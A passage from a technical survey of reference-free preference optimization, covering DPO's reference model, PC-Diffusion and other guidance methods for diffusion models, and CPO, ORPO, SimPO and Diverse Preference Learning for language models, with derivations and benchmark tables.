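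These experiments trained models of at most 12 billion parameters and all used GPT-4 as the judge, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models. They do show that DPO is sensitive to its reference model, but the best results came from adjusting or improving the reference, and removing it did worse than well-tuned DPO. A separate classifier removes the reference from the loss without changing the target, so it doesn't remove the base model's bias.

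### Memory and computation

The reference model in DPO is frozen and needs no gradients, so it takes much less computation than the generator being trained. A common estimate is that computing gradients takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. If running a model forwards on one response is one unit, each pair takes six units for the generator and two for the reference model, so removing the reference model saves about a quarter of the computation. Storing the reference probabilities in advance also saves most of that quarter if training makes several passes through the data.

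Jiang and colleagues remove the frozen copy differently, by replacing the KL penalty with ordinary next-token training on the data that produced the starting model. This frees the memory the copy used, but the generator has to process the extra data.

A separate classifier can take much less compute to train than a generator, especially if it is smaller, but some of that saving is lost when people use the system. A generator trained with DPO produces one answer per prompt, while best-of-16 requires generating and scoring 16. Reinforcement learning avoids this repeated work, but training then requires the generator, the classifier and usually a reference model, which is more than DPO needs. Removing the reference model from the classifier's loss therefore saves the most compute when the generator stays frozen and steering it takes little compute.

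## A preference classifier that steers a frozen image generator

Diffusion models suit this arrangement because a classifier can adjust each of their many denoising steps. PC-Diffusion (Wang et al., November 2025) does this, combining the reference-free loss derived above with classifier guidance, an older technique for making an image model produce a chosen kind of object.

### Classifier guidance

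Here, $x_0$ is a finished image, $x_T$ is pure noise, and $x_t$ is an image with $t$ steps of noise left. Sampling runs from $x_T$ to $x_0$.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied classifier guidance to large image models, building on earlier work by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. They trained a classifier to recognise categories of object, such as breeds of dog, in images with any amount of noise. To generate a corgi, the sampler favours steps towards images that the classifier recognises as corgis. For a category $y$, the probability of a step becomes

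$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y) = Z\, p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, p(y \mid x_{t-1})$$

The image model supplies $p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$ and the classifier supplies $p(y \mid x_{t-1})$. The factor $Z$ rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Sampling exactly from this product is usually impractical, but there is a good approximation when the steps are small. The image model's own step follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Close to $\mu$, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is nearly a straight line with some gradient $g$. Adding that line to the logarithm of the bell curve gives

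$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + g \cdot (x-\mu) = -\frac{\|x-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

The result is the same bell curve with its mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$. If a pixel has a mean of 2.0, a variance of 0.25 and a gradient of 0.8, its new mean is 2.2. The sampler takes its usual step and adds a small shift in the direction that increases the classifier's confidence.

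In practice the classifier's gradient pushed too weakly. Dhariwal and Nichol found that the classifier gave their finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the right category, but the images didn't look right. Multiplying the gradient by 10 raised that probability to nearly 100% and improved FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 33.0 to 12.0 (lower is better). The images also became less varied. Recall, the share of real images that the model's output covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Multiplying the gradient by $s$ is equivalent to replacing the classifier's probability with its $s$-th power, which concentrates the output on images to which the classifier assigns the highest probability.

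Most image generators now follow their prompts through *classifier-free guidance*, in which the model predicts the noise with and without the prompt and the sampler exaggerates the difference. PC-Diffusion uses this to follow the prompt and adds a separate classifier for human preferences.

### PC-Diffusion's classifier and loss

The classifier $S$ takes an image, and for some tasks the prompt, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use it to reweight the base model's distribution at every noise level:

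$$\hat p(x_t) = N_t\, p(x_t)\, S(x_t)$$

This is a tilted distribution in which $\log S$ takes the place of the score divided by $\beta$, and $N_t$ rescales the total to 1. To move from one noise level to the next, they define a guided step:

$$\hat p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, \frac{S(x_{t-1})}{S(x_t)}$$

A step becomes more likely if it raises $S$ and less likely if it lowers $S$.

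The loss comes from Diffusion-DPO, an adaptation of DPO to image models by Wallace and colleagues. Since the probability of a finished image is hard to compute, Diffusion-DPO compares the tuned model with the reference model one denoising step at a time. If the frozen base model is the reference, its step probability cancels, and only the ratio of the two values of $S$ is left. The loss for a preferred image $w$ and a rejected image $l$ is then

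$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta T \log \frac{S(x^w_{t-1})}{S(x^w_t)} - \beta T \log \frac{S(x^l_{t-1})}{S(x^l_t)}\right)$$

Training averages this loss over preference pairs and randomly chosen steps. Suppose removing one step of noise raises $S$ from 0.50 to 0.52 for the preferred image and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.49 for the rejected one. The log ratios are 0.039 and −0.020, a difference of 0.059. With $\beta T = 10$, the margin is 0.59, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.64, and the loss is 0.44.

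Although $S$ lies between 0 and 1, it isn't the probability that people like an image. Like other scores trained on pairs, $\log S$ has an arbitrary zero point, so an image with $S = 0.9$ could just as well have $S = 0.45$.

Even multiplying $S$ by a different constant at each noise level leaves the loss unchanged, because the two images in a pair always have the same amount of noise. For example, multiplying $S$ by 0.8 at step $t$ and by 0.5 at step $t-1$ changes both log ratios by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. Training therefore doesn't determine whether $S$ generally rises or falls as an image becomes cleaner. This matters later because the sampling procedure compares values of $S$ at different noise levels.

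### From single steps to finished images

People compared finished images, but the loss compares single steps. Adding up the log ratios over all the steps connects the two:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{S(x_{t-1})}{S(x_t)} = \log S(x_0) - \log S(x_T)$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the values for the finished image and the pure noise remain. If $S$ has the same value for all pure noise, the noise term cancels between the two images, and the total margin is

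$$\beta\left[\log S(x^w_0) - \log S(x^l_0)\right]$$

This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry margin with $\beta \log S$ as the score. The assumption about noise is reasonable because pure noise contains no information about either image, but the loss does not enforce it.

Training averages the losses computed at each step instead of directly minimising the loss for this total margin. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) explains how Diffusion-DPO justifies this with Jensen's inequality, under which a convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function's values. Since $-\log \sigma$ is convex, the average loss per step is at least as large as the loss for the whole path from noise to image.

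For example, with $\beta = 1$ and two steps, the preferred image's log ratio might be 1.0 higher than the rejected image's at one step and 0.4 lower at the other. The total margin is then 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.437. The step loss multiplies each difference by $T = 2$, which gives margins of 2.0 and −0.8, with losses of 0.127 and 1.171 that average 0.649.

Lowering the average loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss for the finished images. The two losses are equal only if every step contributes equally to the total margin, which is unlikely in practice because very noisy images contain little evidence about which picture people preferred. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) also describes Diffusion-DPO's single-step loss as an upper bound. So the loss that Wang and colleagues prove equivalent to DPO is, more exactly, equivalent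 to Diffusion-DPO's single-step loss.

### When the guided steps are valid probabilities

The probabilities of all possible next steps must add up to 1. For the guided step, the total is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[S(x_{t-1}) \mid x_t\right]}{S(x_t)}$$

where the average covers the steps that the base model might take. The total is 1 only if $S(x_t)$ equals the expected value of $S$ after the next step.

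Suppose the base model is equally likely to turn a noisy image into either of two cleaner images, with $S$ equal to 0.9 and 0.3. The expected value of $S$ is 0.6. If the noisy image also has $S = 0.6$, the guided probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If it has $S = 0.4$, the guided values are 1.125 and 0.375, which aren't probabilities because they add up to 1.5.

An accurate classifier in ordinary guidance meets this condition automatically, because the chance that a noisy image will turn into a corgi is the average of that chance over the possible next steps. $S$ isn't a probability of this kind, and in the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper, neither the definition of $S$ nor the loss imposes the condition.

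Their first theorem states that the guided steps carry the reweighted distribution from one noise level to the next. When $p(x_t)\,S(x_t)$ multiplies the guided step, $S(x_t)$ cancels, and summing over all $x_t$ leaves $p(x_{t-1})\,S(x_{t-1})$ up to a constant. The algebra holds even when the guided step's probabilities from a given noisy image don't sum to 1, but a program can sample from them only after rescaling them so that they do. Rescaling would be harmless if the total were 1.5 from every noisy image. If it were 1.5 from some images and 0.8 from others, rescaling would change their relative weights, and the sampler would no longer reach the distribution in the theorem.

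### How PC-Diffusion generates an image

Wang and colleagues use the same approximation as classifier guidance and steer the generator with the gradient of $\log S$. One step goes as follows.

1. The base model takes its usual denoising step from $x_t$.
2. The program adds $\gamma \sigma_t^2 \nabla \log S(x_t)$, where $\gamma$ is a guidance weight, to produce a candidate for $x_{t-1}$.
3. If $S$ is at least as high for the candidate as for $x_t$, the program accepts it.
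4. Otherwise, it runs the base model backwards to turn the candidate into a new $x_t$, then repeats the guided step.
5. After five failed attempts, it accepts the latest candidate anyway.

The straight-line approximation gives a guidance weight of 1, but the experiments use 25,000. By the argument for classifier guidance, this amounts to replacing $S$ with $S^{25{,}000}$. If one image's $S$ is 0.1% higher than another's, its probability relative to the other image grows by a factor of about 71 billion.

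A weight of 25,000 may be less extreme than it looks. The loss multiplies $\log S$ by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ lets the classifier fit people's choices with tiny differences in $S$. If $\beta$ were 3,000 and people preferred one image to another 70% of the time, the ideal values of $\log S$ for the two images would differ by only 0.00028. A weight of 1 would then have almost no effect, while a weight of 25,000 would increase the preferred image's relative probability about 1,200 times. The main text gives no value for $\beta$, so the strength of the guidance is unclear. The equivalence with DPO at the same $\beta$ applies to a weight of 1, and the straight-line approximation gets worse as the guidance gets stronger.

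Wang and colleagues added the retries to make $S$ rise steadily during sampling. But adding a different constant to $S$ at each noise level doesn't change the loss, so a rise in $S$ may show only that the image has less noise. The test would accept nearly every candidate if $S$ happened to grow as images became cleaner, and reject nearly every one if it shrank. The procedure also can't guarantee a steady rise, because it accepts the latest candidate after five failures.

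Each retry takes two more passes through the base model, one backwards and one forwards, so a step that fails every time takes eleven passes instead of one. The backward pass comes from zigzag sampling, which Wang and colleagues use because it adds information about the prompt's meaning to the noisy image. Zigzag sampling might therefore improve images even without a preference classifier, and the published comparisons don't separate its effect from the classifier's.

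### PC-Diffusion's results

Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator from 2022, as the base model and trained the classifier on Pick-a-Pic. Training took 2,000 updates on eight NVIDIA A6000 graphics processors with a batch size of 2. It therefore used 4,000 of the dataset's more than half a million pairs, or 32,000 if each processor had its own batch. The main text doesn't give training hours, but 2,000 small updates to a small network should take far less computation than tuning the generator.

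They compared PC-Diffusion with the untuned base model and with three versions tuned by other researchers. One used Diffusion-DPO. Another used step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), in which a preference model compares candidate images during denoising. The third used KTO, which learns from single images labelled as good or bad. The table shows how often four automated measures favoured PC-Diffusion, first on the PartiPrompts collection and then on the prompts of the HPS benchmark.

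| Opponent | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetics | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.55 / 75.24 | 83.43 / 82.63 | 71.25 / 65.85 | 58.63 / 58.45 |
| DPO | 56.63 / 51.25 | 71.25 / 68.53 | 65.11 / 55.29 | 43.27 / 54.36 |
| SPO | 50.03 / 43.26 | 63.29 / 55.01 | 45.36 / 36.24 | 61.13 / 72.28 |
| KTO | 56.63 / 52.35 | 43.22 / 40.67 | 51.68 / 51.73 | 45.31 / 51.85 |

HPS is a preference classifier like PickScore, the aesthetics measure rates visual appeal without using the prompt, and CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt. PC-Diffusion won seven of the eight comparisons with DPO and averaged 58.2%. It also won five of eight against both SPO and KTO, but several of these wins were tiny, and its average against KTO was 49.2%, slightly worse than a tie. SPO's images scored clearly higher on the aesthetics measure, while PC-Diffusion's followed the prompts better.

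No people judged the images in these tests. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it may share biases from that dataset with PC-Diffusion's classifier. Shared biases probably don't explain the wins over DPO, because those were larger on HPS than on PickScore. The table supports the claim that a small classifier can do about as well as tuning this older generator, at least on automated metrics.

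In another task, the classifier guided the generator to match one of nine kinds of visual condition, such as a depth map, an outline or a pose. Wang and colleagues created the preference labels without human judges, by treating a photograph with its true condition as preferred and one with a mismatched condition as rejected. Compared with up to six specialised methods, PC-Diffusion had the best FID for three of the nine conditions, each time by less than 0.1, and the best match to the text for four. For bounding boxes, its FID of 34.95 was the worst of the three methods tested.

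The classifier may also learn less from these constructed pairs than from pairs of different images. If both halves of a pair contain the same photograph, any term in $\log S$ that depends only on the photograph cancels in the loss. The classifier then learns from the pair which condition fits the photograph, but not which photographs look better. That term can still affect the gradient during sampling.

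### Scoring noisy images

Guidance requires a classifier to give useful scores to half-finished images, but many preference classifiers were trained only on finished ones. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes weak or misaligned gradients as a common problem in guidance with ready-made classifiers, especially at high noise levels. Computing the gradient at every step also makes sampling much slower.

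Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced SPO in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*. They trained PickScore further on human preference pairs, adding the same noise to both images and giving the network the step number. The loss was the ordinary two-way softmax, with no reference model. They then used the resulting *step-aware preference model* to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each step the generator produced four candidates from the same noisy image, and the two that the preference model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair.

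The choice of preference model made a large difference. The untuned generator averaged 20.53 on PickScore, and tuning with the step-aware model raised this to 21.43. Tuning without the step number gave 21.19. When the original PickScore model chose the pairs, the average fell to 20.28, below the untuned generator, even though PickScore was also used to score the results. PC-Diffusion's definition of $S$ includes no step number, so adding one might improve the method.

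Ten people compared 300 pairs of images from the larger generator SDXL. They preferred SPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 58.3% of cases for visual appeal and 52.8% overall.

The step-aware model had trouble with very noisy images, and Liang and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the noisiest quarter of the process. Including it lowered PickScore from 21.43 to 19.77. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes using the diffusion model as the scorer, since it has already learned from images at every noise level. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a *latent*, and this scorer scores the noisy latent without converting it to pixels. It is again trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and without a reference model.

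With this *latent reward model*, the noisiest steps became the most useful. Tuning the generator on only about the noisiest fifth of the steps gave a PickScore of 21.54, almost as high as the 21.69 from using all of them. This may be because the noisiest steps come early in the process, when an image's layout and overall style take shape.

The same paper shows that noise can reverse a preference. If people preferred an image for its fine detail even though the other image followed the prompt better, heavy noise hides the detail but leaves the better match visible. In Pick-a-Pic, nearly half of the preferred images had a lower aesthetics rating than the rejected ones, and more than 70% did worse on aesthetics, prompt matching or both. The researchers therefore kept only 168,539 of 511,840 pairs, those in which the preferred image matched the prompt at least as well as the rejected one and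 looked at most slightly worse. Filtering raised the score on a prompt-matching test from 45.7 to 48.4 and PickScore from 21.49 to 21.69. PC-Diffusion also applies the label for finished images to noisy ones, so conflicting pairs could affect it too.

Training a separate scorer also took less computation than Diffusion-DPO. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the paper reports 240 hours on an A100 processor for Diffusion-DPO, 80 for SPO and 23 for the latent method, including training the scorer. For SDXL, the figures are 2,560, 234 and 92. But a latent scorer works only with generators that share its compression method. A scorer built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved Stable Diffusion 2.1 but lowered SDXL's prompt-matching result from 49.4 to 40.9.

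Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, handle the loss of information more directly. Their scorer, DiNa-LRM, uses Thurstone's model with an uncertainty that grows with the noise:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x^w_t) - r(x^l_t)}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma^2(t) + 0.01)}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t)$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. A score difference of 0.2 gives a predicted preference of 92% between clean images but only 58% when $\sigma(t)$ is 0.5. Training on noisy images therefore doesn't force the scorer to make confident predictions when noise has removed the evidence for them.

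Training on all noise levels also helped DiNa-LRM judge finished images. It averaged 71.5% accuracy on four sets of human choices, compared with 64.9% for a version trained only on clean images. DiNa-LRM adds a moderate amount of noise to a finished image before scoring it, and combining three noise levels raised the average to 72.5%. PickScore averaged 69.5%, and HPSv3, a scorer built on a large model that processes both images and text, averaged 74.8%. The earlier latent reward models reached only about 62%, though they were designed for intermediate steps.

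DiNa-LRM's advantage over PickScore depends on the test set. With a single noise level, it scored 75.0% against PickScore's 65.7% on data from the same source as its training pairs, but was less accurate than PickScore on two of the other three sets. It has a clearer advantage in memory use, needing 51.4% less at peak than HPSv3 when Liu and colleagues tuned a generator by following the scorer's gradient. They also observed overoptimization in long training runs, with unwanted objects appearing in images and styles drifting.

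*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a latent scorer to video. Its 64,390 training pairs include 17,000 with constructed labels, such as a real video paired with a generated one. These easy pairs could teach the scorer to look for superficial signs of generation instead of quality. To prevent this, the researchers cap the margin on easy pairs at the average margin on hard pairs. If hard pairs average 1.2, an easy pair with a margin of 3 no longer affects training. The paper reports preference accuracy 11.0% higher than earlier pixel-based scorers and 14.7% higher than earlier latent scorers.

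### Guidance from fine-tuned generators

Some methods from 2026 guide a frozen generator without any classifier. They use a diffusion model's noise estimate, which gives, up to scale, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable under that model. The difference between two models' estimates therefore gives a direction that makes an image more typical of one model than of the other.

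Jiang and colleagues apply this to DPO. In their preference-guided diffusion (PGD), the base model and a DPO-tuned copy both estimate the noise, and the sampler uses

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{base}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the DPO model's estimate, and a larger weight amplifies what the model learned. The model therefore needs only light tuning, which reduces overfitting. If DPO had reached its ideal solution, the difference between the estimates would match the gradient of the preference score, so it serves the same purpose as the gradient of $\log S$.

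The contrastive version, cPGD, replaces the DPO model with two models trained with the ordinary denoising loss, one on the preferred images and the other on the rejected ones. The sampler adds the difference between their estimates to the base model's estimate. This difference approximates the gradient of $\log(p_+/p_-)$, the log density ratio that a Bradley-Terry classifier learns when winners and losers come from separate sources.

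Jiang and colleagues tested PGD and cPGD with six automated measures on two sets of prompts. For SDXL, PGD beat the base model in 70.3% of comparisons on average and cPGD in 70.8%, compared with 65.2% for an existing Diffusion-DPO model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an existing KTO model had the highest score, at 69.9%, followed by cPGD at 68.8%. PGD's 63.7% was no better than DPO's 63.8%. Guidance also improved generators that already had preference training. For example, adding cPGD to an SPO-tuned SDXL raised its average from 76.9% to 82.2%.

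Their results overlap with Wang and colleagues' on PartiPrompts. The table shows how often each method beat Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetics | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-Diffusion | 61.6 | 83.4 | 71.3 | 58.6 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 67.3 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 53.6 |
| PGD | 68.0 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 55.0 |
| cPGD | 66.4 | 76.9 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

PC-Diffusion does best on three measures and worst on PickScore. Its figures come from a different research group, whose sampling settings may differ, so small gaps mean little. Its low PickScore is still surprising, because PC-Diffusion beat DPO on that measure when Wang and colleagues compared the two directly.

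PGD runs two full models at every step, which doubles the time needed to generate an image, and cPGD runs three. PC-Diffusion runs one full model and a small classifier, not counting retries. Jiang and colleagues also trained a single model to imitate the guided output of cPGD. This removes the extra computation during generation, but the generator is no longer frozen.

*Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines models that other people have already tuned. For each preference, its method (CGG) adds the estimate of a model with a wanted quality and subtracts that of a model with an unwanted one. For example, subtracting a model that draws in an anime style makes images look more like photographs. With five such pairs, CGG was the only method in the comparison to improve on the base model in all five measures,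 raising PickScore from 22.11 to 22.48 and a safety measure from 0.958 to 0.974. A single model tuned for realistic photographs did better than CGG on PickScore and realism but was less safe than the base model.

Lu and colleagues point out that such combinations don't sample exactly from their target, even if every estimate is perfect. The sampler adds noise to each distribution and then multiplies them, which gives a different result from multiplying them first and then adding noise. PC-Diffusion has a similar problem. Adding noise to its reweighted distribution of finished images gives $p(x_t)$ multiplied by the expected $S$ of the finished image. This equals $p(x_t)\,S(x_t)$ only if the classifier predicts that expected value.

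Most of these methods learn preferences without a reference model, but SPO and the latent method from 2025 use one when they tune the generator with a DPO-style loss.

| Method | What learns from preferences | Reference model in that training | Reference model when tuning the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-Diffusion | small classifier | no | generator stays frozen |
| SPO | step-aware preference model | no | yes |
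| Latent reward model (2025) | scorer built from a diffusion model | no | yes |
| DiNa-LRM | scorer built from a diffusion model | no | no, when following the scorer's gradient |
| Reward Lightning | scorer built from a video model | no | no |
| PGD | DPO-tuned copy of the generator | yes | base generator stays frozen |
| cPGD | one copy for preferred images, one for rejected | no | base generator stays frozen |
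| CGG | existing tuned models | depends on the model | no new training |

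## Scoring with the generator's own likelihood, with and without a reference

A language model already assigns a probability to every answer, so it can act as its own scorer. Training can put this probability straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, with neither a reference model nor a separate classifier:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

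As the three-output example showed, this loss has a different target from DPO's because it ignores how likely each output was before training. Three methods from 2024 start from this loss or a similar one, and each adds something to replace the reference model.

### CPO and ORPO

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) comes from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, obtain the loss above from DPO by giving every output the same reference probability, and add the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen output:

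$$L_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The comparison's push fades once the pair is well ranked, but the added term keeps raising the chosen output's likelihood.

Xu and colleagues use a theorem to justify dropping the reference model. It shows that the loss without a reference, plus a constant, is an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference, one that matches the distribution of chosen outputs. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a bound of this form holds for any fixed reference model, good or bad. Such a model shifts each pair's margin by a fixed amount, and the logistic loss never changes by more than the margin does.

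They wanted a comparison because the human translations in their data often scored below the machine ones. For about 2,000 sentences per language pair, they collected a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from their own model. Two automated evaluators scored all three, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected outputs. For translation into English, one evaluator rated the model's version above the human one 73% of the time, so a model that only imitated the human translations would have learned their faults.

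After training with CPO, a 13-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of translation competitions. However, this result averages scores from three automated evaluators, two of which had also labelled the training pairs.

CPO is still used for translation, for instance in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026). *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) points out that CPO tends to penalize rejected outputs too heavily when they are only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and uses a variant called ARPO to reduce this. The problem is to be expected with translation data, where the rejected version may be nearly perfect.

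Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns to imitate example answers. In a preliminary test, Hong, Lee and Thorne (*ORPO*, 2024) fine-tuned a small language model on only the chosen answers from Anthropic-HH. The rejected answers became more likely too, sometimes more likely than the chosen ones, because the model had learned the general form of a conversational reply, which both kinds of answer share.

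ORPO therefore adds a mild penalty for the rejected answer. It first averages the log-likelihood over the tokens of an answer, which gives a typical probability per token:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The odds of an answer are $P/(1-P)$, and the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

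If the chosen answer has a typical token probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.5, their odds are 1.5 and 1, so the predicted preference is 1.5 divided by 2.5, or 60%. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so imitation dominates the loss.

Using the odds also changes the size of the penalty's gradient. The gradient for each answer contains the factor $1/(1-P)$, which is 10 when $P$ is 0.9 and only 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1, so it is largest for answers that the model already finds likely. Hong and colleagues describe this the wrong way round, as a larger gradient when the likelihood is low.

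A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Zephyr, a Mistral model that other developers had trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, scored 10.99%. The two are close to tied, since each figure has a standard error of almost a percentage point, but ORPO used one training stage instead of two. ORPO had a much bigger lead over the researchers' own DPO runs, but that baseline was evidently weak, as one of the runs, on Llama 2, produced output too poor to evaluate.

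### Why raw likelihood favours short outputs

Suppose one answer has five tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.8. The model finds every word of the longer answer more natural, but its total probability is lower:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5 | 20 |
| Probability of each token | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.031 | 0.012 |
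| Log-likelihood | −3.47 | −4.46 |
| Average log-likelihood per token | −0.69 | −0.22 |

With raw log-likelihood as the score and $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that people prefer the long answer only 27% of the time. The long answer would need a probability of 0.84 per token for the two scores to be equal.

Although this score penalises long answers, a model trained with it ends up writing too much. People usually choose the longer answer, and when they do, training has to inflate the probabilities of long texts to offset the penalty. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that a model trained in this way produced long, repetitive output. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82, compared with 0.59 after DPO. The same effect probably explains why the bare-likelihood model in Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiment wrote answers twice as long as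 DPO's.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the handicap by using the average log-likelihood as the score. It also demands that the chosen answer win by a set amount, the *target margin* $\gamma$:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose people prefer the long answer in the table. With $\beta = 2$, its score is 0.94 higher, so the model already ranks the pair correctly. Without a target margin, the loss is 0.33 and the gradient factor is 0.28. With a margin of $\gamma = 1$, the loss rises to 0.72 and the gradient factor to 0.51, which is close to the 0.5 that a pair with equal scores would have without a margin. The model therefore keeps learning from this pair.

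SimPO's target margin worsens calibration by making score differences overstate how strongly people feel. For a pair that splits people 70 to 30, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is minimized at a score difference of 0.85. With $\gamma = 1$, the minimum is at about 1.43, which would normally correspond to an 81% preference.

*RainbowPO* (2024) shows that the log odds ratio in ORPO is at least as large as the difference in average log-likelihood multiplied by $1/(1-P_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. ORPO's comparison therefore resembles SimPO's, with a $\beta$ that depends on how likely the rejected answer is.

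Meng and colleagues also argue that the average log-likelihood, unlike DPO's score, matches how a model generates text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes SimPO in the same terms. The match is loose. Programs that search for a high-scoring text often rank candidates by this average, but ordinary sampling draws one token at a time, so whole answers appear in proportion to their raw probability.

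### SimPO's original comparison with DPO

Meng and colleagues trained two model families, starting each from both a lightly trained "base" version and a publicly released "instruct" version. They tuned every method's settings. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
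| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but CPO and ORPO lost to DPO in every column, so removing the reference model was not an advantage in itself. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, SimPO led DPO by 1.2 to 7.5 points. CPO beat SimPO there once, though its answers were about 50% longer on average across the experiments.

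SimPO needed length normalisation to beat DPO on these tests, but not the target margin. Without the margin, it scored 16.8% on the Mistral base model and 30.9% on the instruct model, still ahead of DPO. With the margin kept but length normalisation removed, it scored 11.9% and 19.1%, well behind DPO. This agrees with the earlier finding that a bare likelihood does worse than well-tuned DPO, and suggests that much of the benefit DPO gets from its reference model on these tests is a correction for length.

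Human votes supported the method in one case. SimPO moved Google's Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, the highest position of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters at the time. Although the generator's loss needs no preference classifier, the training pairs for this model were answers that a strong one had ranked.

The savings were modest. SimPO took about 20% less time than DPO and, unless DPO's program ran the reference model separately, 10% less memory.

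### Diverse Preference Learning and a less favourable ranking

In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) found a different order for the same methods. They trained the small model Phi-3-mini with SimPO, ORPO, KTO and a new method, Diverse Preference Learning. Of these, only KTO uses a reference model. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and also rated all the models' answers to each UltraFeedback prompt side by side.

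| Method | Reference model | Share of wins on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | no | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | no | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| ORPO | no | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| KTO | yes | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| Diverse Preference Learning, averaged likelihood | no | 17.7 | 14.4 |
| Diverse Preference Learning, odds | no | 21.3 | 16.2 |

KTO beat SimPO and ORPO in Nath and colleagues' test, but in Meng and colleagues' tests it lost to SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups. The most likely reason is that Nath and colleagues ran SimPO and ORPO with a software library's default settings. Meng and colleagues had warned that all these methods depend heavily on their settings. Nath and colleagues didn't include a DPO model, so their test doesn't provide an independent comparison of SimPO and DPO.

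Diverse Preference Learning tackles a weakness that all pairwise losses share, which is that a chosen output may still be bad. Its loss has three parts, with weights that vary from pair to pair:

$$L = -\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \gamma \log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l\big) - \eta \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

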